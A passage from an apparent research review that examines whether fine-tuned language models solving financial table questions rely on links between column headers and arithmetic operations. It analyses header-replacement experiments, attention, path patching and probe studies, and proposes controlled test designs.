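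Some of the difficulty with the altered forms may reflect unfamiliarity. A model that has rarely had to express `argmax` as "latest" could struggle with them even if it didn't associate `argmax` with "attendance". The errors help separate these explanations, because a model that relies on the association should keep writing "highest attendance". GPT-2's published errors are of this type, but the scores combine all errors, so they don't show how common this type is.

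A third system, SNOWBALL, had a BLEC score that fell only slightly on the counterfactual samples, from 85.35 to 82.94, while its BLEC* score fell from 72.89 to 51.92. Its sentences mostly kept the right operations and numbers but often lacked the right headers. Liu and colleagues read some of the sentences and found that the system had chosen the wrong headers. One would expect this pattern if the model selects the right operation but attaches it to the wrong quantity.

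A useful control would be altered forms that leave out the familiar header, such as applying `argmax` to "date" and then looking up the score. If models did much better on these, the presence of "attendance" would be the likely cause of the errors.

The counterfactual samples are good evidence that fine-tuned language models learn to pair headers with operations, and that these pairings can outweigh the structure of the input. In Logic2Text, however, the operation is part of the input, and the model misstates what it applies to. The samples do not test table question answering, where the model has to choose the operation itself, so they do not show whether "revenue" in a financial table leads a model to choose subtraction when the question asks for a total.

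### What attention can show

Liu and colleagues also plotted GPT-2's attention weights as it wrote the sentence about the score and the attendance of 5,032. These weights control how much information the model takes from each earlier token. In the last layer, just after the model had produced "highest", the weight on "attendance" was larger than the weight on "score", although `argmax` applied to the score.

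The plot fits their explanation but adds little support for it. It covers a single example, and GPT-2 was about to generate "attendance", so it may have been attending to the word to copy it. In that case, the attention shows where the word came from but not why the model generated it instead of "score". *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention weights as a source of hypotheses that researchers need to test by intervening in the model, for example by switching off one of its parts.

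In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied 16 language models, some trained specially for tables. They found that how much attention a part of the input receives can differ greatly from how much it influences the output. The general instructions at the start of the input received a large share of the attention in most layers but contributed little to the output. The table received a modest share, but its contribution grew in the later layers.

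One of their examples is almost the same question that Neural Programmer answered by taking the top row. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked which nation won the most gold medals, attention in its middle layers focused on the "Gold" header and on the cell containing "China", the answer. This attention to the header isn't evidence of a shortcut, because any correct method has to find the gold column. The same is true of "revenue" in a question about total revenue. Evidence of a shortcut would have to show that the header affects the choice of operation as well as the choice of cells, and attention weights do not separate the two.

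Wang and colleagues blocked attention to the table in five models, a quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking it in either of the first two quarters lowered performance by 44 to 65 points. This confirms that the models need the table, but it cannot isolate an effect of headers on operations because it blocks headers and numbers together.

### Shortcuts inside fine-tuned language models

Researchers have recently located shortcuts inside fine-tuned language models, though on tasks other than table reasoning. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but putting the "negative" actor's name into positive test reviews lowered accuracy on those reviews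 from 84.09% to 54.30%.

To find the cause, they ran the model on the same review twice, once with the actor's name and once with a neutral name. They then copied the activations (the numbers a model computes internally) of one component at a time from one run to the other and measured how the prediction changed. This technique, called path patching, pointed to a few attention heads in the last layers. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and these carried information from the actor's name that pushed the model towards a label. Copying just this pathway into reviews with a neutral name reproduced more than half of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews. Switching the heads off reduced the average effect of the names from 30 points to 6.

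This evidence is much stronger than an attention plot because the researchers changed the suspected mechanism and the behaviour changed too. The study also gives a reason for caution about integrated gradients, which distinguished the planted names from neutral ones less well than the other two attribution methods tested.

Another approach is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a model's activations. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) shows that detecting a cue with a probe doesn't prove that the model relies on it. Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on film reviews with artificial cues. In one version, negative reviews were in capital letters and positive ones in lower case. In another, each review began with a speaker label that matched its sentiment.

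Singh trained one probe to detect the cue and another to detect the sentiment, then measured how closely the two probes' directions aligned, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones. When 99% of the training examples contained the cue, the value for Llama was 0.28 with capital letters and 0.007 with speaker labels. Removing the cue at test time lowered accuracy by 30.2 points with capital letters and 14.0 points with speaker labels. The drop was smaller for speaker labels even though the probe detected them almost perfectly. But the 14-point drop also shows that a cue can do harm even when the value is near zero.

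Probing for headers would have a similar problem. A model that answers a question about revenue has to represent the word "revenue" to find the right row, so a probe would probably detect the word whether or not the model used it to choose the operation.

The closest work on table names concerns SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (*TinySQL*, 2025) fine-tuned three small models to turn requests into SQL queries. They replaced names in either the request or the schema (the list of a table's columns) to see which replacements changed the output. A model with 33 million parameters took the table's name from the schema but copied the column names from the request. The researchers call this an effective shortcut, since the names in the request and schema always matched in their simplest dataset. They then added versions with synonyms, in which "earnings"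 in the request might refer to a column called "salary".

That shortcut affects which column the model names, not which operation it chooses. The dataset is also unlikely to teach a model to link columns with operations, because a program generated the queries and picked the columns at random, with a few restrictions such as allowing sums and averages only for numbers. To test for such a link, researchers could adapt the dataset by pairing "salary" with averages in 90% of the training examples and then asking for the highest salary.

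In *TinySQL*, Harrasse and colleagues also decoded the provisional output of a 500-million-parameter model at each layer and found that SQL keywords became likely in earlier layers than table names. If a financial model also selected an operation before it identified the row in question, a header might have less influence. But the model has access to the header's text from the first layer, so the order in which words appear in the decoded output doesn't rule out an early effect.

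Two studies of arithmetic word problems come closer to showing how a model chooses an operation. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) copied activations between different versions of a problem in Llama-3 8B. The model formed an abstract version of the calculation at around layers 13 and 14, moved the numbers into place at layers 15 and 16, and computed the result at around layer 18. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) used 3,763 pairs of problems, with one problem in each pair needing an extra operation, and located a stage where a model plans its operations.

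None of these studies tests whether a header triggers an operation in a fine-tuned table model. Cho and colleagues do study such models, but they infer the association from lower accuracy when headers change. Researchers could test it directly with existing methods. They could give a fine-tuned model two copies of the small revenue table, one with the row name "revenue" and the other with an unfamiliar name of the same length in tokens, and ask for the total in both cases. They would then copy the activations at the row name from the "revenue" run into the other run, just before the model writes its first operation. The correct operation is `add` in both runs, so a rise in the probability of `subtract` would show that the header makes the model more likely to choose the wrong operation.

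## Replacing headers while keeping the calculation

Cho and colleagues studied header dependence from the outside. In the 2026 study that introduced TaNOS, they changed the data and counted how many programs an ordinary fine-tuned model still got right. They made three kinds of change:

| Change | What is different | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Another field | Terms from engineering, biology, law or science replace the financial headers | Numbers, layout, calculation and the rest of the question |
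| Arbitrary names | Arbitrary tokens replace the headers | Numbers, layout, calculation and the rest of the question |
| Another dataset | Headers, layout, style of question and way of writing programs | The general task, and the kind of company the tables describe |

Replacing headers with arbitrary names isolates their effect best. Using terms from another field isolates it less well, because the new terms have meanings of their own. Switching datasets isolates it least, because much else changes along with the headers.

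### Headers from another field

The researchers started from the same part of FinQA as in their test with one example per operation pattern. It contains 3,944 training questions, 550 development questions and 780 test questions, all of which need only the table. These are among the easier questions in FinQA. Chen and colleagues' best system answered 67.38% of table-only questions correctly, compared with 43.80% of those that needed both the table and the text.

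Cho and colleagues then made four versions of the dataset, with headers from mechanical engineering, biology, law and science. "Revenue Growth" became "Tensile Strength" in the mechanical engineering version and "Cell Viability" (the share of living cells in a sample) in the biology version.

Replacing "Revenue Growth" with "Tensile Strength" can remove a hint about the operation, because the first names a change and the second names a level. Programs that use a row operation such as `table-average` must also contain the new name, but these operations are rare in FinQA.

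For each field, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10% of the training questions, or about 390, then tested all four models on all four fields. The scores below are exact-match program accuracies in percent. Bold marks in-domain accuracy, where the training and test headers come from the same field.

| Headers in training | Mechanical test | Biology test | Legal test | Scientific test | Published cross-domain mean |
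|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | **42.05** | 34.10 | 26.79 | 31.54 | 29.77 |
| Biology | 26.79 | **42.82** | 22.31 | 29.10 | 27.21 |
| Legal | 31.67 | 34.36 | **40.64** | 30.64 | 30.72 |
| Scientific | 31.28 | 31.54 | 23.72 | **36.28** | 27.87 |

The published means do not exactly match the individual scores. The means for the mechanical and biology models would fit if they also included an anonymised test set and another set whose scores the published table omits, perhaps the original financial questions. Any averages here come from the individual scores.

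All four models did best on the field they were trained on. Their in-domain accuracy averaged 40.4%, while the twelve cross-domain scores averaged 29.5%. The worst transfer was from biology to law. The biology model wrote correct programs for 334 of the 780 questions when they had biology headers, but for only 174 when the same questions had legal headers.

The other three models each had their lowest score on the legal version, but the model trained on legal headers scored 40.64% on it, so that version is not unusually hard in itself. Accuracy also fell much less in the reverse direction, with the legal model scoring 34.36% on biology. The drop in accuracy therefore depends on which terms replace which, as well as on whether the model saw them in training.

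Cho and colleagues also tested these models on a version with arbitrary tokens as headers. Scores ranged from 27.95% to 32.18% and averaged 30.0%, almost the same as for headers from another field. Meaningless names might have produced a different result if the models' main problem had been a poor grasp of engineering or legal vocabulary.

With 780 questions, chance could move each score by about 3 points either way. That is well below the average fall of 11 points, but the two smallest falls, both for the scientific model, were only about 5 points. The study also lists only one random seed for training, so it gives little idea of how much the scores would vary between training runs.

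### Models trained on real financial headers

None of the four models had trained on the original financial headers. An earlier paper by three of the same researchers fills this gap. Cho, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Generalizing Numerical Reasoning in table data through utilization of Primitive Descriptions*, fine-tuned a FinQA system based on RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model, and tested it with financial, mechanical, biology and anonymised headers. They used only questions for which a header also appeared in the question or the accompanying text, which left 716 for testing. The program accuracies, in percent, were:

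| Training data | Financial | Mechanical | Biology | Anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the financial questions | 36.73 | 27.10 | 25.28 | 19.27 |
| All the financial questions | 63.83 | 51.68 | 55.73 | 47.21 |

In the older study, accuracy also fell whenever the headers changed. Its scores are not comparable with those from 2026, because it accepted any mathematically equivalent program, but the drops are similar in size.

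The table also shows that ten times as much training data raised every score by between 24 and 31 points, so much of what the model learned from the extra examples was useful under any headers. But the gap between financial and anonymised headers fell only from 17.5 points to 16.6. As a share of the model's accuracy, it shrank from almost half to about a quarter. More examples of the same kind therefore improved the model overall without removing its dependence on familiar headers.

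Unlike LLaMA, the RoBERTa model did clearly worse with arbitrary tokens than with terms from another field. The 2026 study repeated the test with RoBERTa and found the same pattern. A model trained on biology headers scored 23.74% on biology, 20.11% on mechanical engineering and 12.57% on anonymised headers. This may be because anonymisation replaces column headers as well as row headers. If arbitrary tokens replace 2019 and 2020, the table no longer shows which value is from the earlier year, so the model can't use the order unless the question supplies it.

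Cho and colleagues also reported in 2024 that a model trained on FinQA scored 11.49% on questions with financial jargon absent from its training set, compared with 61.54% on the ordinary test set. This test differs from replacing headers because a jargon term can stand for a whole formula that the model was never trained on.

### Arbitrary names in a synthetic dataset

For a larger test of anonymisation, the 2026 study used NumReason-500, a dataset the researchers generated automatically from tables in the annual reports that S&P 500 companies filed with the US financial regulator between 1983 and 2023. Software chose operations and table values, combined them into a program and ran it to get the answer. It then produced a question from a template, and GPT-3.5 reworded the question without changing the program. The dataset has 100,000 questions, with 70,000 for training, 20,000 for development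 and 10,000 for testing.

One question asks for the percentage change in operating cash flow from the first quarter to the second. The program is:

`subtract(85900000.0, 82100000.0), divide(#0, 82100000), multiply(#1, 100)`

The result is 4.63, meaning 4.63%. Anonymisation replaces each header with an arbitrary token and makes the same replacement in the question. For example, the question might become "What is the percentage change in lantern from copper to velvet?", where "lantern" replaces the name of the cash flow row and "copper" and "velvet" replace the two quarters. The program would not change, because it contains only numbers and operations.

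The researchers drew the tokens for training and testing from separate sets. In the 2024 version, which used BERT's numbered vocabulary, the training tokens came from positions 2,000 to 22,000 and the test tokens from positions 22,000 to 25,000. If "lantern" could appear as a header in both, a model trained on anonymised data might do well partly because it had already met "lantern" as a row name or had learned to associate it with subtraction. Because the sets are separate, a high score shows that the model can work with names it has not seen as headers before.

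The precaution matters only for models trained on anonymised headers, because neither set of tokens appeared as headers in the training data of models trained on the original names.

The 2026 results, again in percent, were:

| Training | Original test headers | Anonymised test headers |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 15.87 | 14.44 |
| Original headers | 99.54 | 83.21 |
| Anonymised headers | 99.42 | 99.25 |

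On 10,000 questions, the model trained on original headers made 46 errors when the test headers were original and 1,679 when they were anonymised. The model trained on anonymised headers made only 75 errors on the same anonymised test, so the anonymised questions contained enough information for a model of this size to answer nearly all of them. Because the two models were almost equally accurate on the original test, the 16-point gap between them on the anonymised test must come from the headers they saw in training rather than from a general difference in skill.

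The model without fine-tuning lost 1.43 points of accuracy when the headers changed. This suggests that strange header names do little harm by themselves, but the model answered only 16% of questions correctly, so it had little accuracy to lose.

Another question in NumReason-500 asks for a company's return on equity, and anonymisation removes the name that identifies the formula. But the model trained on anonymised headers missed fewer than 1% of the anonymised questions, so either such cases are rare or something else in the input makes up for the missing name.

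The fall from 99.54% to 83.21% shows that the model clearly depends on headers, but only partly. It still wrote the correct program for about five out of six questions when none of the headers were familiar. The questions came from templates and often contained phrases such as "percentage change" or "combined amount", which point directly to an operation. Questions written by human experts may contain fewer such clues, so the fall could be larger or smaller for them. The score also combines errors in choosing operations with errors in choosing cells.

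In the 2024 study, Cho and colleagues had found a larger fall on a related synthetic dataset, DescJargon-500. Its questions use invented terms such as "Formula1", and a short description defines each term by its quantities and operations. A model trained on original headers fell from 98.2% to 68.2% when they anonymised the test headers, while a model trained on anonymised headers scored 97.2% and 97.1% on the same two tests. Because the descriptions named the operations, at least part of the problem may have been matching unfamiliar names to the right cells.

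### Moving to another dataset

The 2026 study also fine-tuned separate models on FinQA, NumReason-500 and MultiHiertt, and tested each model on all three datasets. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022) built MultiHiertt to provide harder questions than FinQA's, with several tables per document and headers arranged in levels. It has 10,440 questions about 2,513 documents from the annual reports of S&P 500 companies. A document contains 3.89 tables on average, and a table has about 11 rows and 5 columns.

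One of its examples shows why levels of headers matter. A table lists sales by business segment, and under each segment there is a row called "Product" and another called "Service". In 2018, product sales were 2,894 for a segment called Innovation Systems and 11,087 for one called Aerospace Systems. The question asks how much total sales rose in 2018 in the segment that had the most funds in 2017. A second table shows that this was Aerospace Systems. The answer is then

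(11,087 − 10,064) + (2,009 − 2,067) = 965

where the first bracket is the change in product sales and the second the change in service sales. A model that looks for a row called "Product" without checking the segment above it can easily take 2,894, the first such figure in the table. The header is perfectly familiar in this case, and the difficulty comes from the table's structure.

MultiHiertt also has longer calculations than FinQA. Its programs average 2.47 steps, and 33% have at least three, compared with 8% in FinQA. However, MultiHiertt defines only five operations (add, subtract, multiply, divide and exp), so it has no equivalent of FinQA's operations for the sum or average of a row.

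These were the program accuracies, in percent, of the models with ordinary fine-tuning:

| Training data | FinQA test | MultiHiertt test | NumReason-500 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | **68.72** | 43.74 | 39.66 |
| MultiHiertt | 50.51 | **61.96** | 13.60 |
| NumReason-500 | 27.44 | 21.56 | **99.54** |

Each model did much worse on the other two datasets than on its own. The model trained on FinQA lost 25 points on MultiHiertt and 29 on NumReason-500. The model trained on MultiHiertt scored 18 points lower on FinQA than the model trained on FinQA. The model trained on NumReason-500 lost the most, 72 points on FinQA and 78 on MultiHiertt, although it had about 18 times as many training questions as the FinQA model.

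These drops are larger than most of those in the other tests, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of headers. All three datasets cover S&P 500 companies, so the headers are still financial terms when a model is tested on a different dataset. The model trained on NumReason-500 lost only 16 points when arbitrary tokens replaced every header in its own test set, so most of its 72-point drop on FinQA probably has other causes.

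Programs are written differently in NumReason-500 and FinQA. In NumReason-500, the program for the change in operating cash flow ends by multiplying by 100, while published FinQA examples of percentage change end with the division. For the small revenue table, a model trained on FinQA would therefore get 0.2, while the NumReason-500 style would add `multiply(#1, 100)` and give 20. Both programs express the same percentage change, but only one can match the reference. The format of a number can also matter. In the cash flow program, the same amount appears first as 82100000.0 and then as 82100000. A model trained on thousands of such programs can learn this quirk, but a model trained on FinQA is unlikely to reproduce it.

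Another problem is that some questions in NumReason-500 ask for invented quantities such as "operation_2", defined as 100 times the difference between the number of shares and costs and expenses. A model trained on NumReason-500 could learn this definition, but a model trained on FinQA would have to guess unless the prompt included it.

MultiHiertt's table layouts and longer calculations add further difficulties. Zhao and colleagues examined 100 errors by their best model and found that 43 involved a wrong number or piece of text, 21 a missing number, and 19 a wrong program. The model was trained on MultiHiertt itself, so finding the right values is hard even without a change of dataset.

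MultiHiertt also overlaps with FinQA, because Zhao and colleagues took 2,119 of its questions, about a fifth of the total, from FinQA to add variety. If some of these were in the test data, the model trained on FinQA may already have been trained on them. The model trained on MultiHiertt may also have been trained on some of FinQA's test questions. Either overlap would make transfer between the two datasets look easier than it is. The official test answers for MultiHiertt are private, and CodaLab's *MultiHiertt Competition* hosts the leaderboard. The 2026 study does not specify which part of the dataset it used for testing, so its scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

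The earlier RoBERTa system transferred even less well between datasets. In 2024, Cho and colleagues reported that it scored 5.62% on NumReason-500 after training on FinQA, and 1.48% on FinQA after training on NumReason-500. They noted that the two datasets come from the same field and similar sources. The low scores are therefore good evidence that fine-tuned systems can be narrow, though they do little to show that headers are the reason.

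In a smaller test in the 2026 study, Cho and colleagues changed both the field and the dataset, testing models trained on financial questions on 122 expert-written questions about biology tables. The tables had layouts absent from the training data, and the questions differed in wording and style of reasoning. The model with ordinary fine-tuning on all the financial data scored 62.30%, only 6 points below its score on FinQA. With so few questions, chance could account for a difference of that size. The biology questions may also have been easier, but the result shows that an ordinary fine-tuned model can sometimes answer questions about real tables from another field.

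## What a fall in accuracy does and does not show

Accuracy fell whenever Cho and colleagues gave an ordinary fine-tuned model unfamiliar headers. They conclude that such models memorise links between headers and operations, but a program can fail to match its reference for other reasons. The new name may hide a formula that the old name conveyed, be odd enough to disrupt the model's reading, or keep the model from finding the row. The calculation may also be right but written differently from the reference. Any of these would lower program accuracy even if the model had learned no link between "revenue" and percentage change.

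### Knowledge and shortcuts

Sometimes a name determines the operation. "What was the return on equity?" calls for dividing net income by shareholders' equity, and nothing else in the question specifies that formula, so a model that divides when it reads "return on equity" is using financial knowledge. But people ask many different things about revenue, so a model that computes percentage change whenever it reads "revenue" is using a shortcut.

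Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make this distinction precise. Suppose a feature of the input, such as a word, has the value x, and the correct output is y. With the rest of the input held fixed, they define two probabilities:

- Necessity: in an example with x and y, the probability that the correct output would change if something else replaced x.
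- Sufficiency: in an example with neither x nor y, the probability that the correct output would become y if x were put in.

A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, because replacing "Spielberg" does not make the review more or less favourable. The word "not" often has high necessity but low sufficiency. It can make one sentence contradict another, but only in combination with the other words.

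The question "What was the percentage change in revenue?" would require the same operations if any other quantity replaced "revenue". Putting "revenue" into a question about total costs would not change the addition that question requires. The name "revenue" is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the choice of operation. But "return on equity" has high necessity, because replacing it with "net income" removes the need for division.

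*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) draws a related distinction between two senses of "spurious correlation". One concerns whether a single feature helps predict the label, and the other whether the label should stay the same when the feature changes. "Revenue" may well predict division in financial questions, although changing the name should not change the operation.

Joshi and colleagues argue that changing a feature is a fair test of robustness only when the feature is irrelevant. If the feature is necessary, even an ideal model should change its prediction. Researchers testing headers should therefore use questions that state the operation, and separately analyse header names that stand for formulas.

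NumReason-500 contains both kinds of question. Lost information explains little of the 16-point fall in accuracy on this dataset, because the model trained on anonymised headers answered more than 99% of the same questions correctly.

However, the input may have included the operation. Cho and colleagues note that a question about return on equity no longer reveals the ratio after anonymisation, so the model has to get the ratio from the operation sketch, a short formula that accompanies the question. Every question in NumReason-500 has a sketch, but the paper does not specify whether the models received it in this test. If they did, they had less need to guess the operation from a header, and their errors were more likely to involve the wrong cells.

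The study has no equivalent control for FinQA, where financial knowledge probably matters more. Chen and colleagues examined 50 errors by their best system and attributed 15% to the retriever and half of the rest to missing financial knowledge. One question was about how much of its credit lines a company had drawn. The reference program subtracts 554 from 746, but the system multiplied 554 by a million. Replacing the names in a question like this would remove the clues to a calculation that models already often get wrong.

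Researchers can test whether accuracy fell because the column's meaning was lost by keeping the arbitrary name and explaining what it means. *Synthetic SQL Column Descriptions and Their Impact on Text-to-SQL Performance* (2024) replaced every column name in database queries with a code such as A11, and found that accuracy improved significantly when the model also received descriptions of the columns. In the revenue example, a note could explain that "lantern" means money received from customers. If accuracy recovered, the missing meaning would be a likely cause of the fall. But the description might also bring back the shortcut, because a model that links "revenue" to percentage change may do the same with a paraphrase.

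### Unfamiliar words

An arbitrary word can also make a problem harder to read. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) tested models on mathematical versions of ten puzzles about number systems. Some versions left the operators implicit, as in "twenty-three" for twenty plus three, and others used a random word as the operator. When the puzzles used word-like strings, models did better on average with no operator than with a random word for it. The test was small, and the random words stood for operations, whereas a header names a quantity.

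The LLaMA results support this explanation less, because arbitrary tokens lowered accuracy about as much as real terms from another field. However, "tensile strength" is also a strange label for a row of dollar amounts, so both kinds of replacement could have disrupted the model's processing of the table. Odd words may be a bigger problem for RoBERTa, which did worse with arbitrary tokens than with real terms.

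Researchers could test whether unfamiliar words cause the fall in accuracy by changing "revenue" to "turnover", a normal word in a company report. If they do, accuracy should hardly fall with this change. But that result would also be compatible with a shortcut, because the two words are close in meaning and a pretrained model could represent them similarly enough to transfer the association with an operation from one to the other.

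A more direct check would be to ask for a single value, such as "What was lantern in 2020?" A model that returns 120 has matched the name to the right cell. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) uses this kind of check when it changes the rules of familiar tasks. For arithmetic in base 9, for example, it asks the model which integer comes after a given number, to check that the model has understood the change. FinQA's notation has no operation that just returns a cell's value, so researchers would have to add such an operation and include lookup questions in the training data.

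### The right operation on the wrong row

A header may be irrelevant to the choice of operation and still be essential for finding the row. Suppose the revenue table also lists costs:

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| revenue | 100 | 120 |
| costs | 60 | 75 |

For the percentage change in revenue, the correct program is `subtract(120, 100), divide(#0, 100)`. A model could make at least two different mistakes:

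- `subtract(75, 60), divide(#0, 60)` has the right operations but uses the wrong row.
- `add(120, 100)` uses the right row but has the wrong operation.

Only the second program could be a sign of a link between "revenue" and an operation, but both lower program accuracy equally. Cho and colleagues do not report how many errors were of each type.

An unclear name can cause an error in a database query without affecting the operation. In *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026), a model had to count carcinogenic compounds in a table called "molecule", where a column called "label" held the relevant information. Its query used the counting operation but was wrong. When the researchers gave the table and column more descriptive names, the model used the same operation and wrote a correct query.

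In the system that Cho and colleagues used, the right row may also be missing before the generator starts, because a retriever passes on only three rows or sentences. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) shows that some retrieval models are sensitive to headers. It tested how well they could distinguish a table from a slightly altered copy. Two models, Qwen3-E4B and Stella, did better when the copy had a renamed header than when it had different cell contents. Qwen3-E4B scored 0.810 with the renamed header and 0.578 with the different contents, and Stella scored 0.771 and 0.611.

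That study retrieved whole tables and left the query unchanged. In the header tests on FinQA and NumReason-500, the new name also appears in the question, so a retriever can still match the question to the header. With ordinary headers, retrieval causes few errors. Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues (2025), in *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning*, reviewed 100 errors by a newer system on FinQA and attributed 9% to retrieval, 7% to faulty questions or reference answers, and the rest to reasoning or calculation. Neither this review nor the one by Chen and colleagues covers renamed headers.

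Researchers can control for retrieval errors by giving the generator the correct rows, as Chen and colleagues did with ordinary headers. If this removed most of the fall in accuracy caused by new headers, the retriever would be the source of the problem. If the fall remained, the generator would be the source, and researchers would have to inspect its programs to see whether the operations or the numbers were wrong.

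### Different ways of writing the same calculation

Unlike NumReason-500, FinQA does not usually multiply percentage changes by 100, but it is inconsistent. The copy of FinQA on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, contains both styles:

- Growth in a power company's net revenue: `subtract(959.2, 991.1), divide(#0, 991.1)`, which gives −0.032.
- Percentage decrease in deferred acquisition payments: `subtract(34.8, 1.2), divide(#0, 34.8), multiply(#1, const_100)`, which gives 96.55.

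Programs from the two datasets may not match even when both multiply by 100, because FinQA writes the number as `const_100` and the NumReason-500 example writes it as `100`. For a decrease, the FinQA growth program gives a negative number, while the other FinQA program reverses the subtraction and gives a positive one.

Some reference programs are wrong. One question asks for the growth rate of an amount that rose from 1.6 to 2.5 billion dollars. The correct result is (2.5 − 1.6) / 1.6 = 0.5625, but the reference program divides 2.5 by 1.6 and then by 1.6 again, which gives 0.977, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

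Such differences matter when a model moves between datasets. They do little to explain a fall in accuracy when only the headers change, because the training and test programs then follow the same conventions. They could still contribute if FinQA's annotators multiplied by 100 more often for some quantities than for others, because the header would then help a model predict which style to use. With a new header, the model might do the right calculation in the wrong style, which would reflect a real but harmless association between a header and an operation.

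Scoring by execution accuracy would not fully solve the problem, because one style gives 0.2 and the other gives 20. Signs can cause the same problem. Khatuya and colleagues describe a case in which lease obligations fell from $148 million to $124 million. The question asked for the "variation", and the model answered −24 when the reference answer was 24. A fairer comparison would accept mathematically equivalent programs and count differences of scale and sign separately.

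With ordinary headers and sketches, LLaMA fine-tuned on all the table-only FinQA questions had an execution accuracy of 73.97% and a program accuracy of 69.87%. At least 4% of its programs therefore gave the right number without matching the reference. Cho and colleagues report only program accuracy for the tests with changed headers, so it is unclear whether this happened more often in those tests.

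### Operations chosen at random

The larger problem with NumReason-500 is that its headers carry little information about the operation. The generating software sampled the operations and then picked cells at random, with some restrictions on their types and units. These restrictions cannot have been very strict, because one of the published programs subtracts costs and expenses from a number of shares.

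In the invented training data, knowing the header lowered the loss because "revenue" usually went with percentage change. If "revenue" had gone with each operation half the time, knowing the header would not have lowered the loss, so fine-tuning would not have encouraged the model to link "revenue" to either operation. NumReason-500 is closer to this second case, except that named ratios such as return on equity and invented quantities such as "operation_2" have fixed formulas.

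A model trained on the original headers could have come to depend on them without linking them to operations. This model's 70,000 training questions came from the accounts of large US companies, which use many of the same row names, so it could have learned to find rows by recognising those names. Replacing the names with arbitrary tokens would then make it pick the wrong cells even if it chose the right operations. The 16-point fall on NumReason-500 is therefore good evidence that the model depends on headers, but weak evidence that it links them to operations.

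The tests based on FinQA are more relevant to the link between headers and operations. Finance professionals chose both the quantities and the calculations, so a header may well predict the operation. However, these tests have weaker controls for lost information and unfamiliar words.

All these results could also vary between training runs, and Cho and colleagues list only one random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports results for models trained with five different seeds on standard language tasks. On one task, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points (a variance of 18.22). Variation of that size could explain a fall of 5 points, like the smallest ones in the tests with headers from other fields, but it is unlikely to explain a fall of 16 points, especially with 70,000 training questions.

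### Crossing headers with operations

A better experiment would change the header and the operation independently. Suppose that a model's training questions about revenue mostly ask for percentage change. Researchers could then test it on four kinds of question, with the new name in both the table and the question:

| | Usual operation | Unusual operation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar header | percentage change in revenue | total revenue |
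| New header | percentage change in lantern | total lantern |

For "lantern", the usual operation is the one that usually goes with "revenue", the name it replaces.

To count wrong operations and wrong cells separately, researchers could replace the numbers in each program with placeholders and compare its sequence of operations with the reference. They would treat equivalent programs as correct, including those that differ only by a final multiplication by 100. A program with the right operations but the wrong numbers, or the right numbers in the wrong order, would count as a cell error.

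The invented figures below show what each explanation predicts. Each entry gives operation errors plus cell errors per 100 questions, assuming no program contains both.

| Explanation | Familiar header, usual operation | Familiar header, unusual operation | New header, usual operation | New header, unusual operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header–operation association | 2 + 3 | 40 + 3 | 18 + 3 | 18 + 3 |
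| Lost information | 2 + 3 | 2 + 3 | 18 + 3 | 18 + 3 |
| Unfamiliar words | 2 + 3 | 2 + 3 | 10 + 11 | 10 + 11 |
| Failure to find the row | 2 + 3 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 19 | 2 + 19 |

Every explanation predicts that accuracy will fall from 95% to 79% when a question asks for the usual operation. A test that only replaces headers and mostly asks for the usual operations therefore cannot distinguish between the explanations.

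The four explanations predict different results when a question combines a familiar header with an unusual operation. If the model has linked "revenue" to percentage change, it often gives the percentage change when the question asks for the total. Under this explanation, a new header removes the misleading cue, and accuracy on unusual operations rises from 57% to 79%. Under the other three, accuracy falls from 95% to 79%. The shortcut explanation still predicts some operation errors with new headers, because a model that has relied on header names may not have learned to use the question's wording well.

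The figures for lost information apply to questions that depend on the name for part of the calculation. If every question states its operation, as the revenue questions do, lost information should cause no extra errors. Failure to find the row is easy to recognise because the extra errors are in the choice of cells. Unfamiliar words could cause both types of error, so the figures split them equally, but the real proportions could differ. A real model could also have several of these problems at once.

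Totals might be harder than percentage changes. Researchers could test this by including a header with the opposite pattern, such as restructuring costs, which mostly appeared with totals in the invented training data. If totals were harder in general, the model would also make many errors on total restructuring costs. If it had instead learned to associate headers with operations, it would do well on those questions and make errors on the percentage change in restructuring costs.

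The unusual questions in the revenue experiment, which ask about totals, should also use phrases that the model has often seen in training, because unfamiliar wording may itself lower accuracy. Joshi and colleagues compared two tests of whether models wrongly assume that one sentence follows from another when the two share most of their words. On sentence pairs where this assumption fails, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large was right 56.2% of the time in one test and 93.6% in the other. The harder test contained constructions that were rare in the training data, such as some passive sentences, so its low score could not be due to the shortcut alone.

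The type of operation error also matters. If a model is asked for total revenue but divides one year's revenue by the other's and returns 1.2, it has made an operation error, but not the one the association predicts, which would return 0.2.

The counterfactual samples that Liu and colleagues wrote for Logic2Text come closest to this design, because they combine familiar headers with operations that rarely accompany them. But the set has no matching samples with new headers, and the input already specifies the operation. A version for financial tables would need new questions and reference programs, because existing data contains few unusual combinations. With 200 questions of each kind, chance could move each accuracy score by up to about 7 points either way, so the test could detect differences as large as those in the invented example.

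## Which step fails when columns are renamed

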